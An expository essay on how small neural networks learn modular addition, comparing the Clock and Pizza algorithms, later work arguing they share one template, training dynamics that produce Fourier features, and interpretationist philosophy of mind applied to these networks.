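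Removing the accompanying circles from the trained network's embeddings lowered accuracy only from 100% to 99.7%, while keeping only those circles gave 16.7%. They mattered slightly more early in training. In a network with constant attention, after 600 passes through the data, removing one accompanying circle lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that these circles form early to make up for the weakness of the main ones, and that weight decay later reduces their influence.

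### The weights of a trained Pizza

The evidence from Model A concerns its logits and embeddings. To see how trained neurons double the angle, Zhong and colleagues examined the weights of a related network without attention, which adds the two embeddings and passes the result through two layers of neurons. When they removed the ReLU from the second layer, accuracy stayed at 100% and the loss fell slightly, so the network needs only one ReLU layer.

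Nearly every neuron in that layer contributes to only one circle. For the first circle, 44 neurons have non-negligible weights. The researchers wrote the weighted sum of these neurons as a function of a point's angle t on the circle, and found that it closely follows 8cos(2t + 2). Apart from the scale and a fixed shift, this is the cosine of the doubled angle. So the trained network carries out the step that the Pizza account requires, but with a more complicated mixture of neurons than the simple formula using absolute values.

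### Between constant and learned attention

To find out when each type appears, Zhong and colleagues trained networks between the two designs. They introduced the *attention rate*, a number α from 0 to 1. If M is the table of attention weights that a head computes and J is a table of the same size filled with ones, the network uses

M′ = αM + (1 − α)J.

An attention rate of 0 gives the constant attention of Model A, and 1 gives the learned attention of Model B. The researchers trained one-layer transformers at random attention rates, first with an embedding width of 128 and then with widths from 32 to 512.

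At a fixed width, networks had the characteristics of the Pizza when the attention rate was low and of the Clock when it was high. The attention rate at which networks switched from Pizza to Clock rose roughly linearly with width. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to the linear layers gaining more than attention from extra width, because the linear layers handle longer vectors while each attention weight is still a single number.

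If this trend continues, a wide enough network should learn a Pizza even with ordinary attention. The researchers tried a width of 1,024 with the attention rate at 1, and after several attempts they got a network with a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 0.995, which meets their definition of a Pizza. This result is stronger evidence than Model A's symmetry because this network's design does not force it to treat the two inputs alike. It also shows that attention does not have to multiply even when it can. Even in a network that ended up as a Clock by these measures, the logits had a Pizza-like pattern early in training, which gradually disappeared.

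The paper's introduction calls the change between the types a sharp phase transition, a term from physics for sudden changes such as freezing. Elsewhere the researchers describe the change as continuous and suggest that some networks may be hybrids, with some circles working as Clocks and others as Pizzas, but they do not analyze how a hybrid works. If hybrids exist, a single score for a whole network could hide its use of two procedures.

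The same two types appeared when the researchers replaced ReLU with GeLU and when they gave each input position its own set of embeddings. In networks without attention, the learned algorithm depended more on the design. Networks that added the two embeddings could learn Pizzas, especially with an extra layer. When the embeddings were instead joined into one longer vector, the networks generally had very high distance irrelevance. Their logits resembled a Clock's but didn't match exactly, and Zhong and colleagues left these networks for future study.

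### Networks without circles

The comparison of Clocks and Pizzas covers only networks whose embeddings form circles, and most of the trained networks did not qualify. Among the one-layer transformers that got every held-out sum right, Zhong and colleagues classed 34.31% as circular. The share was 9.95% with two layers, 11.55% with three and 6.08% with four.

They made this division with a measure called *circularity*. For each of the four strongest directions in the embeddings, they found the single frequency that best matches the values along that direction and calculated its share of the total strength. Circularity is the average of the four shares, so it is 100% if all four directions are pure waves. Models A and B both scored about 99.8%, above the researchers' minimum of 99.5%.

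Some of the networks that failed this test arranged the numbers along a line, and others arranged them on a looping curve in three dimensions. The researchers did not work out how these networks add. Some may use familiar procedures and fail only because the threshold is strict. For instance, if a network has two circles of almost equal strength, each of its strongest directions can mix two frequencies, which lowers the score even though the circles are there.

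The claim that small changes in design lead to different algorithms is based on about a third of the one-layer networks. It is unknown whether the other two thirds use a Clock, a Pizza or something else.

### The ReLU layer as numerical integration

Yip and colleagues, who objected to treating the neuron layer as a black box, wanted to know why dozens of neurons with irregular weights should add up to a doubled angle. They trained 151 transformers with constant attention and p = 59, and studied one of them closely. (In summarising the earlier paper they appear to reverse the attention rate, giving constant attention the value 1.)

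For most neurons in their main network, a single frequency accounts for more than 96% of the variance in the preactivation and more than 98% in the output weights. The preactivation and the output weights each have a *phase*, the angle by which the wave is shifted. If the phase of a neuron's preactivation is φ, the phase of its output weights is almost exactly 2φ. Later, He and colleagues found the same doubling in their network without attention.

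Leaving out the factor that depends on a − b, the contribution of one neuron to the score of candidate c is then proportional to

ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ).

At a given frequency, the neurons have many different phases, spread around the full circle. Adding up their contributions is like estimating the area under a curve with thin rectangles. Each neuron supplies one rectangle, whose height is the value of the expression at its phase and whose width comes from the size of its weights. With infinitely many neurons, the sum would become an integral, which has an exact value:

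∫ ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos(w(a + b − c)),

where φ runs once around the circle, from −π to π. The other products cancel over the full turn and only the wave in a + b − c is left. The recipe of Zhong and colleagues turns out to be the same calculation with eight neurons spaced 45 degrees apart. Using more neurons makes the approximation better.

Yip and colleagues checked this in two ways. They first calculated the true error of the rectangles over all inputs, which was between 3% and 5% of the average size of the integral at the network's four frequencies. They then derived a guaranteed limit on the error from the weights alone, which was between 48% and 70%. This limit is loose, but getting any limit below 100% without running every input shows that the explanation captures something about how the layer works. They say they do not fully understand why the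 true error is so much smaller.

The pattern is common but not universal. In 100 of the 151 networks, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and its output. Those 100 networks had 358 network-frequency pairs in total, and in 82% of these pairs the true errors were all below 10%.

### Pizza networks with Clock-like logits

Yip and colleagues found that the Clock formula fitted their main network's logits better than the Pizza formula did, accounting for 98% of the variance against 86%. This is puzzling because the network's constant attention cannot perform the multiplication that the Clock algorithm requires.

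To find the cause, they split ReLU into two parts, using ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2. The part with the absolute value produced logits that matched the Pizza formula at 99% and the Clock formula at 85%. The discrepancy therefore came from the other part, x/2, which is linear. Most neurons also respond weakly to a second frequency, twice their main one, and through the linear part this adds a score proportional to

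−cos(w(a − b)) · cos(w(a + b − c)).

Zhong and colleagues had given the same formula for their accompanying pizzas.

In a plain Pizza, the score is multiplied by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which ranges from 0 to 1. If the network subtracts 0.42cos(w(a − b)) from this factor, the result stays between 0.42 and 0.72. This correction removes most of the dependence on a − b, so the score is close to the Clock's multiplied by a constant.

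A related calculation shows which wrong answers the correction holds back. He and colleagues analyzed networks that square their preactivations instead of applying ReLU, which makes the extra factor cos²(w(a − b)/2). The score then splits exactly into three waves:

½cos(w(a + b − c)) + ¼cos(w(2a − c)) + ¼cos(w(2b − c))

The first wave supports the correct answer, while the other two support 2a and 2b. For 3 + 5, the network supports 6 and 10 half as much as it supports 8. These false peaks remain even when the network uses every frequency with evenly spread phases, as He and colleagues prove, but the correct answer still scores highest. The correction that Yip and colleagues found is a negative multiple of the two false waves, so it lowers the scores of 2a and 2b.

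The correction had little effect on accuracy in Model A but a large effect on the logits of Yip and colleagues' network. The difference may come from weight decay, which Zhong and colleagues set to 2 and Yip and colleagues set to 0.01. Stronger weight decay could have pruned more of the second frequency. In either case, the pattern of the logits does not reliably identify the algorithm that produced them. Zhong and colleagues treat dependence on a − b as the distinguishing feature of a Pizza, but a network can average its two inputs, double the angle with ReLU and still produce logits that look more like a Clock's.

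## The case that all these networks run one algorithm

In 2025 one research group made two separate claims that would unify the Clock and the Pizza. In May, McCracken and colleagues argued that they are different circuits that carry out the same template, so a network could contain a real Clock and still follow the template. In December, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argued that networks with learned attention do not contain the Clock that Zhong and colleagues described. If so, the two kinds of network never ran different procedures.

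The dispute bears on the *universality hypothesis*, the conjecture that networks trained on similar tasks learn similar internal solutions. If it holds, an explanation of one network helps to explain others. The Clock and the Pizza looked like a clear counterexample, with nearly identical networks learning two different algorithms from the same data. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues point out that if the counterexample were right, a large language model might hold many unrelated circuits for a single task.

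### Splitting a sum into remainders

The template takes its name from the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Since 91 = 7 × 13, and 7 and 13 share no factor other than 1, you can identify any number from 0 to 90 by its remainders when divided by 7 and by 13. McCracken and colleagues give the example of a number that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. (Their main text misprints the 13 as 3, but their appendix has it right.) The first condition allows 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on, the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on, and 10 is the only number below 91 on both lists.

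Addition works on the remainders separately. For example, to add 55 and 46 modulo 91, one can start with their remainders on division by 7, which are 6 and 4. These add up to 10, which is 3 modulo 7. Their remainders on division by 13 are 3 and 7, which add up to 10. The only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainders of 3 and 10 is 10, which matches the direct calculation, 55 + 46 = 101 = 91 + 10.

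Mathematicians call each of these lists a *coset*. A neuron that computes a wave can respond identically to every number in a coset if its frequency shares a factor with the modulus. With modulus 66 and frequency 11, the wave repeats every six numbers, so the neuron responds identically to all numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by 6. With modulus 67, which is prime, a wave of frequency 11 takes slightly more than six numbers to repeat. Each of the numbers 0, 6, 12 and 18 therefore lies about 5 degrees from the one before on the circle, and the neuron's response changes gradually along the series. McCracken and colleagues call such a run of neighbours on a circle an *approximate coset*.

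They had first expected networks with composite moduli to learn the exact theorem. Instead, a network often learned just one frequency that fitted the modulus, alongside others that did not, and the neurons for both kinds of frequency behaved alike. It is unclear from their results how strongly networks prefer exact cosets. In 100,000 training runs with modulus 91, and another 100,000 with the prime modulus 89, every frequency was about equally common. With modulus 66, however, every design they tried favoured frequencies that give exact cosets.

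### What one neuron contributes

The template assumes *simple neurons*. With w standing for 2πk/p as before, a simple neuron has the preactivation

cos(w(a − s)) + cos(w(b − t)),

where s and t are the two inputs to which it responds most. Its output weight for a candidate answer c is proportional to cos(w(c − s − t)), so it gives most support to the answer s + t.

The sum 55 + 71 = 13 (mod 113) shows how this helps. At frequency 14, neighbours on the circle are 8 apart. A neuron with s = 47 and t = 71 fires strongly on this input, because 55 is one step from 47 and 71 matches t exactly. The neuron gives most support to 47 + 71 = 5 (mod 113), which is one step from the correct answer, 13. In general, if a is a few steps from s and b is a few steps from t, then a + b is a few steps from s + t.

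Other neurons at frequency 14 favour other answers near 13. Their combined support is highest for 13, followed closely by 5 and 21, then by 110 and 29. At frequency 35, a step is 42 instead of 8, so the next-best answers are 55 and 84, followed by 42 and 97. Only 13 scores highly at both frequencies. In this method, called the *approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem* (aCRT), the neurons at each of a few frequencies narrow the answer to a set of nearby candidates, and the last layer adds up their scores. Unlike the exact theorem, it never rules a candidate out completely.

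McCracken and colleagues prove that simple neurons in the first layer fire on an approximate coset that contains the correct answer, and that neurons in later layers fire on combinations of such sets. The theorem is weaker than it seems because the definition of an approximate coset is so broad. A wave is positive over half its circle, so an approximate coset can include half of all the numbers, and the definition would even allow the whole circle. The researchers say the proof is short because the definition is broad. A neuron that received the Clock's angle sum would also fire on an approximate coset, so the theorem can't be used to distinguish the two procedures. The argument therefore depends mainly on the experiments, which test whether trained neurons are simple.

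### Why a handful of frequencies is enough

The exact theorem splits a modulus n into at most about log n parts, because a number cannot have more prime factors than that. McCracken and colleagues derive a matching figure for the approximate version. They model the score of a candidate c as the sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over m randomly chosen frequencies, all with equal strength. The correct answer then scores m. They conclude that it beats every wrong answer by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, if

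m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

With ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.156, the condition reduces to m > ln n. For n = 113, this requires at least five frequencies, the number that Nanda and colleagues found in their main network. By the formula, five frequencies have even odds of giving a margin of at least 0.78. The network's actual frequencies give a larger margin, about 2.4, if they carry equal weight.

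The derivation is partly heuristic. It replaces each cosine with an approximation that is poor for candidates far from the peak, and the researchers say they do not know which values of ρ and δ best describe real networks. Their measurements are stronger support for the conclusion than the proof. They trained transformers and networks without attention on moduli up to several thousand, and the number of frequencies closely followed a logarithmic curve, which was much the same for constant and learned attention.

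This similarity is weaker evidence for a shared algorithm than it may appear. The model uses the Clock's scoring formula, so a network that multiplied coordinates would need about as many frequencies as one that did not.

### Tests across depths, widths and moduli

McCracken and colleagues tested the simple-neuron model by replacing each neuron's preactivation with the best-fitting formula. They trained transformers and attention-free networks with one to four layers of neurons, using ten learning rates and a wide range of weight decays, with ten runs for each combination. For most combinations, all ten networks still answered every sum correctly after the replacement.

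In networks without attention, a formula that summed waves in a and waves in b described the neurons well enough at every depth. In transformers it was enough only in the first layer, because many neurons in later layers also needed a wave in a + b, the quantity the Clock computes. Deeper transformers kept 100% accuracy only when the formula included this second-order term.

In one-layer networks, the fit of the simple-neuron model also depended on width. The researchers trained 500 networks of each design at four widths, from 512 to 16,384 neurons, with modulus 59. In the narrower networks, many neurons carried a weak second frequency, which faded as the layer became wider. The simple-neuron model omits this second frequency, but Yip and colleagues had traced the Clock-like logits of their Pizza network to such a component. The model can therefore preserve every answer while omitting something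 that affects the logits.

Another exception appeared in about a quarter of a large set of runs without attention, where some neurons combined several frequencies that were multiples of one another. In the network the researchers examined, deleting a whole cluster of these neurons barely changed accuracy.

These results make a good case that first-layer neurons in all these networks take the same form, but sharing that form isn't enough to make their procedures one algorithm. McCracken and colleagues call the shared template minimal. They also conjecture that the template extends to other groups, citing earlier work that found coset circuits in networks trained to combine permutations.

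### Discs and doughnuts

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues looked at all the neurons of one frequency together. Each sum produces one preactivation in each neuron, so it corresponds to a point in a space with as many dimensions as there are neurons. They asked what shape the points for all possible sums form.

Write a simple neuron's preactivation as cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + χ), where φ and χ are its phases for the two inputs. The angle-sum identity expands it to

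cos φ cos(wa) − sin φ sin(wa) + cos χ cos(wb) − sin χ sin(wb).

If the two phases are equal in every neuron, this becomes

cos φ (cos(wa) + cos(wb)) − sin φ (sin(wa) + sin(wb)).

The inputs now matter only through the two sums in brackets. These are the coordinates of the sum of the two circle points, which is twice the Pizza's midpoint. The points form a flat disc however many neurons there are, and each neuron measures how far the midpoint lies in one direction.

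If the phases for a and b are independent, cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb) all matter separately. The points then lie on a *torus*, the surface of a ring doughnut, with one circle for each input. If the phases differ only slightly, the torus is nearly flat, with the points spread mostly over the disc and only a little in the other two dimensions.

Neither shape is the Clock's circle, because the Clock needs cos(w(a + b)), which no weighted sum of the four quantities can produce. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". The definition of a simple neuron already excludes the Clock, so the mathematics supports this conclusion only if there is evidence that the neurons in trained networks are simple.

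Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found their most direct evidence in the networks that Zhong and colleagues published as examples, Model A for the Pizza and Model B for the Clock. They examined the neurons of one frequency in each network, 17 in Model A and 21 in Model B. In both, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variance in the preactivations, and the points formed the Pizza's disc. The neurons of Model B also responded most strongly when the two inputs were close together on the circle. But in a network that takes the two embeddings joined end to end, four dimensions each accounted for about 25% of the variance, as expected for a torus.

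This is a serious problem for Zhong and colleagues' account. If their description is right, the points in Model B should lie on a circle, with all sums with the same answer at the same place. The test covers one frequency of one network, but they chose that network to illustrate the Clock.

Model B's logits did look more like a Clock's, but this is compatible with the disc. The neurons can depend on the difference between the inputs while the logits hardly do, if later weights cancel most of that dependence. Yip and colleagues had found such a cancellation in a network with constant attention, but nobody has shown that it happens in Model B.

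### Larger samples of networks

To see how typical these two networks are, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained one-layer networks of four designs: two with attention, either constant or learned, and two without, one of which adds the embeddings while the other concatenates them. The main text mentions 703 networks drawn from the four designs, but two appendices give 703 for each design, or 2,812 in total.

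The researchers recorded the input pair (a, b) that activated each neuron most strongly. If a neuron's two phases are equal, that pair has a = b. The pairs lay exactly on the a = b diagonal in networks that added the embeddings, but were scattered widely in networks that concatenated them. In both kinds of attention network, the pairs stayed close to the diagonal, with somewhat more spread when the attention was learned.

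They compared the designs using *maximum mean discrepancy*, a statistic that is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. They also applied it to the two measures Zhong and colleagues devised, gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance.

| Designs compared | Inputs that neurons prefer | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant and learned attention | 0.034 | 0.775 | 0.208 |
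| Constant attention and added embeddings | 0.097 | 1.273 | 0.753 |
| Constant attention and joined embeddings | 0.199 | 1.350 | 1.226 |

The two attention designs are the closest pair in every column. (A figure caption in the paper gives 0.024 instead of 0.034 for the first entry.) Every difference in the table is still statistically significant, so the distributions are similar but not identical. The two designs are far apart on gradient symmetricity, and the researchers label that gap a "very strong difference" in their table, yet they describe the designs in the text as very close under all measures. In the same passage, they place both designs far from plain vector addition, but in a heading in the main text they call all three nearly the same.

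The small number in the first column and the large one in the second may be compatible because they measure different things. The neurons' preferred inputs describe how the network responds to actual numbers. Gradient symmetricity describes how a logit reacts to tiny changes in an embedding, and most such changes produce a vector that doesn't represent any number. Two networks could form the same disc from all 3,481 possible sums and still react differently to these artificial inputs. Learned attention can produce this difference because changing an embedding also changes the attention weights.

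The last set of tests used topology, the study of features of a shape that survive stretching and bending. The researchers counted the connected pieces, loops and enclosed hollows in each set of points, using 100 runs each of networks with one, two and three layers. A disc has one piece and no loops, a circle has one loop, and a torus has two loops and a hollow. In the first layer, both attention designs and the networks that add their embeddings mostly formed discs. Later layers formed discs or circles, and the logits approached a circle. Networks with joined embeddings went directly from a torus to a circle.

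On its own, the count for a disc is weak evidence, because a straight line and a solid ball also have one piece and no loops. Two sets of points can therefore match in this test and still have very different shapes. The method also missed small holes, and some logits it classed as discs turned out to be rings when the researchers checked them. The earlier finding that two dimensions account for nearly all the variance is more informative about the first layer, because it rules out a solid ball and most other shapes with the same count.

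### A weak multiplication in the attention layer

An appendix to the December paper qualifies its main conclusion. In networks with learned attention, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found some first-layer neurons whose preactivations mix the usual two waves with a second-order wave in a + b. They infer that attention acts as a nonlinear step too weak to give every neuron the second-order form.

So learned attention performs some of the multiplication that the Clock needs, even though the simple waves dominate. The evidence supports the claim that these networks are not pure Clocks, which would complete the angle sum before the neurons. *The Geometry and Topology of Modular Addition Representations*, a shorter 2025 paper by Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, goes further and calls the Clock and Pizza circuits "equivalent representations". The evidence does not support this, because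 a Clock's circle and a Pizza's disc are different shapes. The group has shown that the networks people had *called* Clocks and Pizzas have nearly equivalent representations.

The evidence also doesn't settle what happens in the networks without clear circles, which made up about two thirds of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained successfully. The December paper doesn't discuss these networks, but McCracken and colleagues do in an appendix, where they say they answer all the open questions about them. In one network with modulus 91, they plotted the strongest directions of the embeddings in pairs. The numbers formed a circle when both directions had the same frequency and a looping curve when the frequencies differed.

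This explains the looping curves but not why so many networks failed the circularity test, which scores each direction separately and so doesn't depend on how the directions are paired. If those networks only mix two circles of similar strength, they could rely on the same neurons, but nobody has checked this in the networks that Zhong and colleagues set aside.

### Which account the evidence refutes

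The December paper rejects a narrower version of the Clock than the procedure Nanda and colleagues described in 2023. In the narrower version, which comes from Zhong and colleagues, attention does all the multiplication, so the angle sum is computed before it reaches the neurons. The disc in Model B contradicts that claim.

Much of the 2023 account still holds. The logits follow waves in a + b − c, and the last layer reads the cosine and sine of the combined angle from the neurons. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues propose that every network they studied approximates a map from the torus to the circle, and the formula for that map is the pair of angle-sum identities. In their view, the designs differ only in the intermediate shapes. In *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, a summary of the group's work, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues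 state that both kinds of transformer contain "Pizza" neurons in the first layer and "Clock" interactions in later layers and in the logits.

The summary also contrasts its results with those of Nanda and colleagues, who fitted the neurons with formulas containing products of waves. The results differ less than this suggests, because Nanda and colleagues described the neurons' outputs, after ReLU, while the simple-neuron model describes their inputs, before ReLU. ReLU turns a sum of two waves into something that includes their product, so both descriptions can be correct for the same neuron.

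One disagreement may remain, because Nanda and colleagues reported that two of the four attention heads in their main network computed products, at frequencies 35 and 52. If these products are large, some of that network's neurons receive more than simple waves. The 2025 experiments used other networks, mostly with modulus 59, so they don't show how large the products are in Nanda's network.

The universality hypothesis has more support than it did in 2023, at least for this task, because the two transformers that seemed to refute it have first layers of nearly the same form. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues want to include the networks with joined embeddings too, because a disc is a flattened torus, and they ask whether networks always recover one universal shape or a projection of it. This wider version may be too easy to satisfy. Any neuron that takes a weighted sum of the two circles produces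 some projection of the torus, so the proposal adds little to the finding that the neurons are simple. Flattening also loses information. Each point on the torus identifies both inputs, but the disc does not preserve their order, and different answers are hard to tell apart near its centre.

### Responses and later work

McCracken and colleagues presented their paper at NeurIPS 2025, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues presented theirs at ICLR 2026. Zhong and colleagues do not appear to have replied in print to either paper.

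Other researchers have been slow to adopt this view. *The Discrete-Log Clock*, from June 2026, still calls the algorithm for modular addition "fully reverse-engineered" and cites the two 2023 papers. *Grokking Can Be Steered*, from November 2026, still treats the Pizza as a separate algorithm. It tested a range of learning rules and reports that every rule that led to grokking produced the standard Fourier procedure and not the Pizza. Its checks included the input frequencies and the fit of a trigonometric formula to the logits. But its networks receive the two inputs joined end to end. Zhong and colleagues had already found Clock-like logits in networks of that type, and the torus account predicts them too, so the result does not show which side is right.

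*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) examines universality with an automated method that does not assume a particular algorithm. In three two-layer transformers trained with p = 53, the method extracted a compact core that appeared when the networks grokked and worked by rotation. The networks could use different frequencies, and different numbers of them. With continued weight decay, they gained more rotations after solving the task. This fits the idea of a shared template with variable parts, but it doesn't show how the first layer combines the inputs.

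A large language model also shows signs of a related procedure. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) examines how Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answers questions about hours, days and months. The model first computes an ordinary base-10 sum using waves of several periods, then maps the result to a cycle of 12 or 7, rather than adding on the cycle directly. The researchers isolated 28 neurons that write to these waves. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* describes neurons in Llama that specialise in remainders, some for division by 2 and others for division by 5. Because 2 and 5 share no factor, the two remainders together fix the last digit of a sum, as in the exact Chinese Remainder Theorem. Llama and the small networks both use waves and divide the work by period, but none of the small networks uses Llama's two-step method.

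### Why training produces waves

All these accounts begin with waves, but a network's initial weights are random, and its design has no circles built in. Andrey Gromov (2023), in *Grokking Modular Arithmetic*, constructed weights that solve the task with one layer of neurons that square their inputs. Each neuron computes a wave of a single frequency, and together the neurons cover every frequency. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Emergence via Margin Maximization*, proved that such a solution maximises the *margin* by which the correct logit exceeds the wrong ones. As He and colleagues note, this proof uses a non-standard penalty on the weights. It also doesn't show that training will reach this solution.

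He et al. link the network's final solution to the start of training. While the weights are still small, the network gives every answer almost the same probability. The ordinary loss is then approximately a constant minus the average margin, so reducing the loss amounts to increasing that margin.

They then follow what happens inside a single neuron that squares its input. At each frequency, its input weights contain a wave with strength α and phase φ, and its output weights contain a wave with strength β and phase ψ. Early in training the strengths change at these rates:

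dα/dt ≈ 2p · αβ · cos(2φ − ψ)

dβ/dt ≈ p · α² · cos(2φ − ψ)

The equations for each frequency involve no other frequency, so each grows independently. Growth is fastest when ψ = 2φ, and training also shifts the phases towards this alignment, because it pushes the output weights towards a wave with phase 2φ and the input weights towards one with phase ψ − φ. Once ψ equals 2φ, the weights already have these phases, so they grow without changing phase. This explains the doubled phases that Yip and colleagues found in a trained transformer.

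The equations also explain why one frequency comes to dominate. The rates depend on products of the strengths, so a strong wave grows disproportionately fast. Suppose two frequencies are perfectly aligned, each has α² = 2β², and one starts 10% stronger. When the stronger one has grown tenfold, it is twice as strong as the other. When it has grown a hundredfold, it is 11 times as strong, provided the weights are still small enough for the equations to apply. He and colleagues call this a lottery, because the random starting weights determine which frequency dominates.

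Waves can also appear one after another. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) studies a network that squares its preactivations, using modulus 20. The network receives each number as a pattern of three waves of different strengths. Training goes through a series of plateaus, and the network learns a new wave as it leaves each one.

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* objects that He and colleagues presuppose that waves are relevant to addition, because they decompose the weights into waves. The paper instead starts from statistics of the training data and examines which of them drive the early gradients towards waves. The objection is fair as a point about explanation, but the decomposition assumes very little, since any list of p numbers is a sum of waves. He and colleagues derive from the addition table the substantive result that waves of different frequencies grow independently on this task.

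The theory explains the waves better than it explains the features at issue in the Clock and Pizza dispute. The network that He and colleagues study adds the two inputs before they reach its neurons, so each neuron's two phases are equal by design. Their analysis therefore does not explain why a transformer with learned attention should also keep its phases nearly equal. The solutions of Gromov and of Morwani and colleagues use every frequency, as do trained one-layer networks without learned embeddings. Adding learned embeddings or a second layer cuts the number to a handful. McCracken and colleagues discovered this effect and say they do not know why it occurs.

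## The interpretationist view of what the networks compute

Researchers compared the Clock and the Pizza by examining the internal workings of networks. Interpretationists instead ask which description makes the best sense of what a system does as a whole. By that test, all networks that get every sum right are alike, because they all add modulo p. The philosophers who developed this view argued for it by considering people and their beliefs.

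### Understanding a stranger

Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter who knows nothing about a speaker's language. In his example, if a man named Kurt says "Es regnet" when it rains, the words probably mean that it is raining. But the inference works only if Kurt has noticed the rain, and the interpreter does not yet know what Kurt believes. In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), Davidson therefore argued that the interpreter has to work out the speaker's meanings and some of his beliefs together.

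The interpreter starts by assuming that the speaker is mostly consistent and right, which philosophers call the principle of charity. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that Davidson's interpreter may use only behaviour. Davidson held that if two interpretations fit the behaviour equally well, no further fact makes one of them the correct one.

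Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, gave the interpreter much more to go on. The interpreter knows all the physical facts about a man named Karl, down to the masses and charges of his particles, and must work out what Karl believes, desires and means. This interpreter is only a way of dramatising the problem. Lewis wanted to know how the physical facts determine the mental ones, not how anyone could find them out. His answer was that Karl's beliefs and desires are those that best fit a set of common-sense principles about people. For example, they should give Karl good reasons for what he does and be roughly what we would have believed and wanted in his place.

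In 1974, Lewis counted Karl's brain as part of the data but made little use of it. His principles mostly connect beliefs with behaviour and with the evidence a person has encountered, and his preferred method starts by consulting the physical facts only about behaviour and evidence.

### Three ways to predict an alarm clock

Daniel Dennett made prediction the test of an interpretation. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes three strategies, which he calls stances, for predicting what something will do.

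Someone taking the *physical stance* predicts what an object will do from its material and the laws of physics. This should always work in principle, but it is often far too much work. Someone taking the *design stance* ignores the material and assumes that the object works properly. For example, almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring by looking at where it is set, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. Design descriptions vary in detail, and one can describe a clock's gears without mentioning the metal. If the clock can no longer be assumed to work properly, for instance because someone has pumped it full of liquid helium, only the physical stance will help.

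Someone who takes the *intentional stance* towards an object treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will act accordingly. This almost always works for people, and it also works for a chess computer. For Dennett, a believer is simply a system for which this strategy reliably predicts a lot of behaviour. Someone believes that there is milk in the fridge if that belief is part of the interpretation that best predicts their behaviour.

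Under this definition, an interpretation counts only if it gives us predictions we didn't already have. Dennett uses this test to exclude a lectern, which stands still just as it would if it believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to stay there. "Adds modulo 113" easily passes the test, because someone who knows only that rule can predict how a trained network will answer sums they have never seen it do.

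One can use the rule without attributing beliefs to the network. Calling the network an adder takes the design stance at a very abstract level, like saying that an alarm clock rings at the time it is set for. The Clock and the Pizza are more detailed design descriptions, closer to a description of the alarm clock's gears.

### What makes a pattern real

A useful description might still be a convenient fiction. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, answers this worry with pictures made of 900 black and white dots. A program prints ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on, producing five black bars, and random noise then changes some of the dots. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If there is little noise, sending the rule for the bars and a list of exceptions takes far fewer. With enough noise, the list is long enough to cancel the saving. By Dennett's definition, a pattern is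 real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot copy, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

The same calculation can be done for the networks. With p = 113, a complete table of answers has 12,769 entries of just under 7 bits each, or about 87,000 bits. The rule that generates the table, (a + b) % 113, takes 13 characters of code, or about 100 bits. If a network got 1% of the sums wrong, the rule and a list of the errors would still take less than 3,000 bits, so the network would be an adder with a little noise. For a network that had memorised 30% of the sums and got the rest wrong in no particular pattern, using the rule would save less than a fifth of the bits needed for a full table.

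Dennett also considers an objection by the philosopher Robert Nozick. Martians with enough computing power could predict people's behavior particle by particle, without mentioning beliefs. This might suggest that people are believers only from the point of view of less clever observers. Researchers are in the Martians' position with these small networks, since they know every weight and can calculate every answer from the weights alone.

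Dennett replies that the Martians, who track only particles, would not see that many different finger movements and tones of voice are interchangeable ways for a stockbroker to order 500 shares, because the market responds in the same way to all of them. Trained networks are interchangeable in the same sense. If a program needs sums modulo 113 and uses only the answers, you can replace one network that always answers correctly with another, and nothing else in the program will change.

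The best argument for treating all the networks as one kind of thing is an analogy with people. W. V. Quine, whose work Davidson and Dennett built on, compared speakers of one language to bushes clipped into identical elephants, with different twigs and branches inside each. Two people can both believe that there is milk in the fridge without having matching neurons. If a difference in wiring were enough to give them different beliefs, hardly any two people would agree. By the same reasoning, a difference in wiring shouldn't be enough to make two networks compute different things. Nanda and colleagues counted their networks as running one algorithm, even though the networks were trained from different random weights and used different frequencies.

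### The Clock and the Pizza from the design stance

The difference between the Clock and the Pizza is still real. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett produces the same black bars by a second process, which scatters dots around five centres, then repeatedly drops a narrow window onto the picture and gives all the dots inside it the majority colour. This process sometimes puts an edge one dot out of place, so one can tell the results apart on close inspection. Dennett argues that it can still be rational to ignore this and describe both pictures as bars, but he doesn't deny that there are two processes.

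He also accepts that one system can contain patterns at several levels. His example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off according to how many of their neighbours are on. The cells never move, but a shape made of five of them, the glider, travels diagonally across the grid, and another shape, the eater, can destroy it. Enthusiasts use gliders and eaters to predict what will happen without calculating every cell. In principle, one could build a computer out of these shapes and have it play chess, and then the quickest way to predict the grid would be to look for a good chess move. In the networks, circles and midpoints are at an intermediate level, like the gliders, between the weights and the sums.

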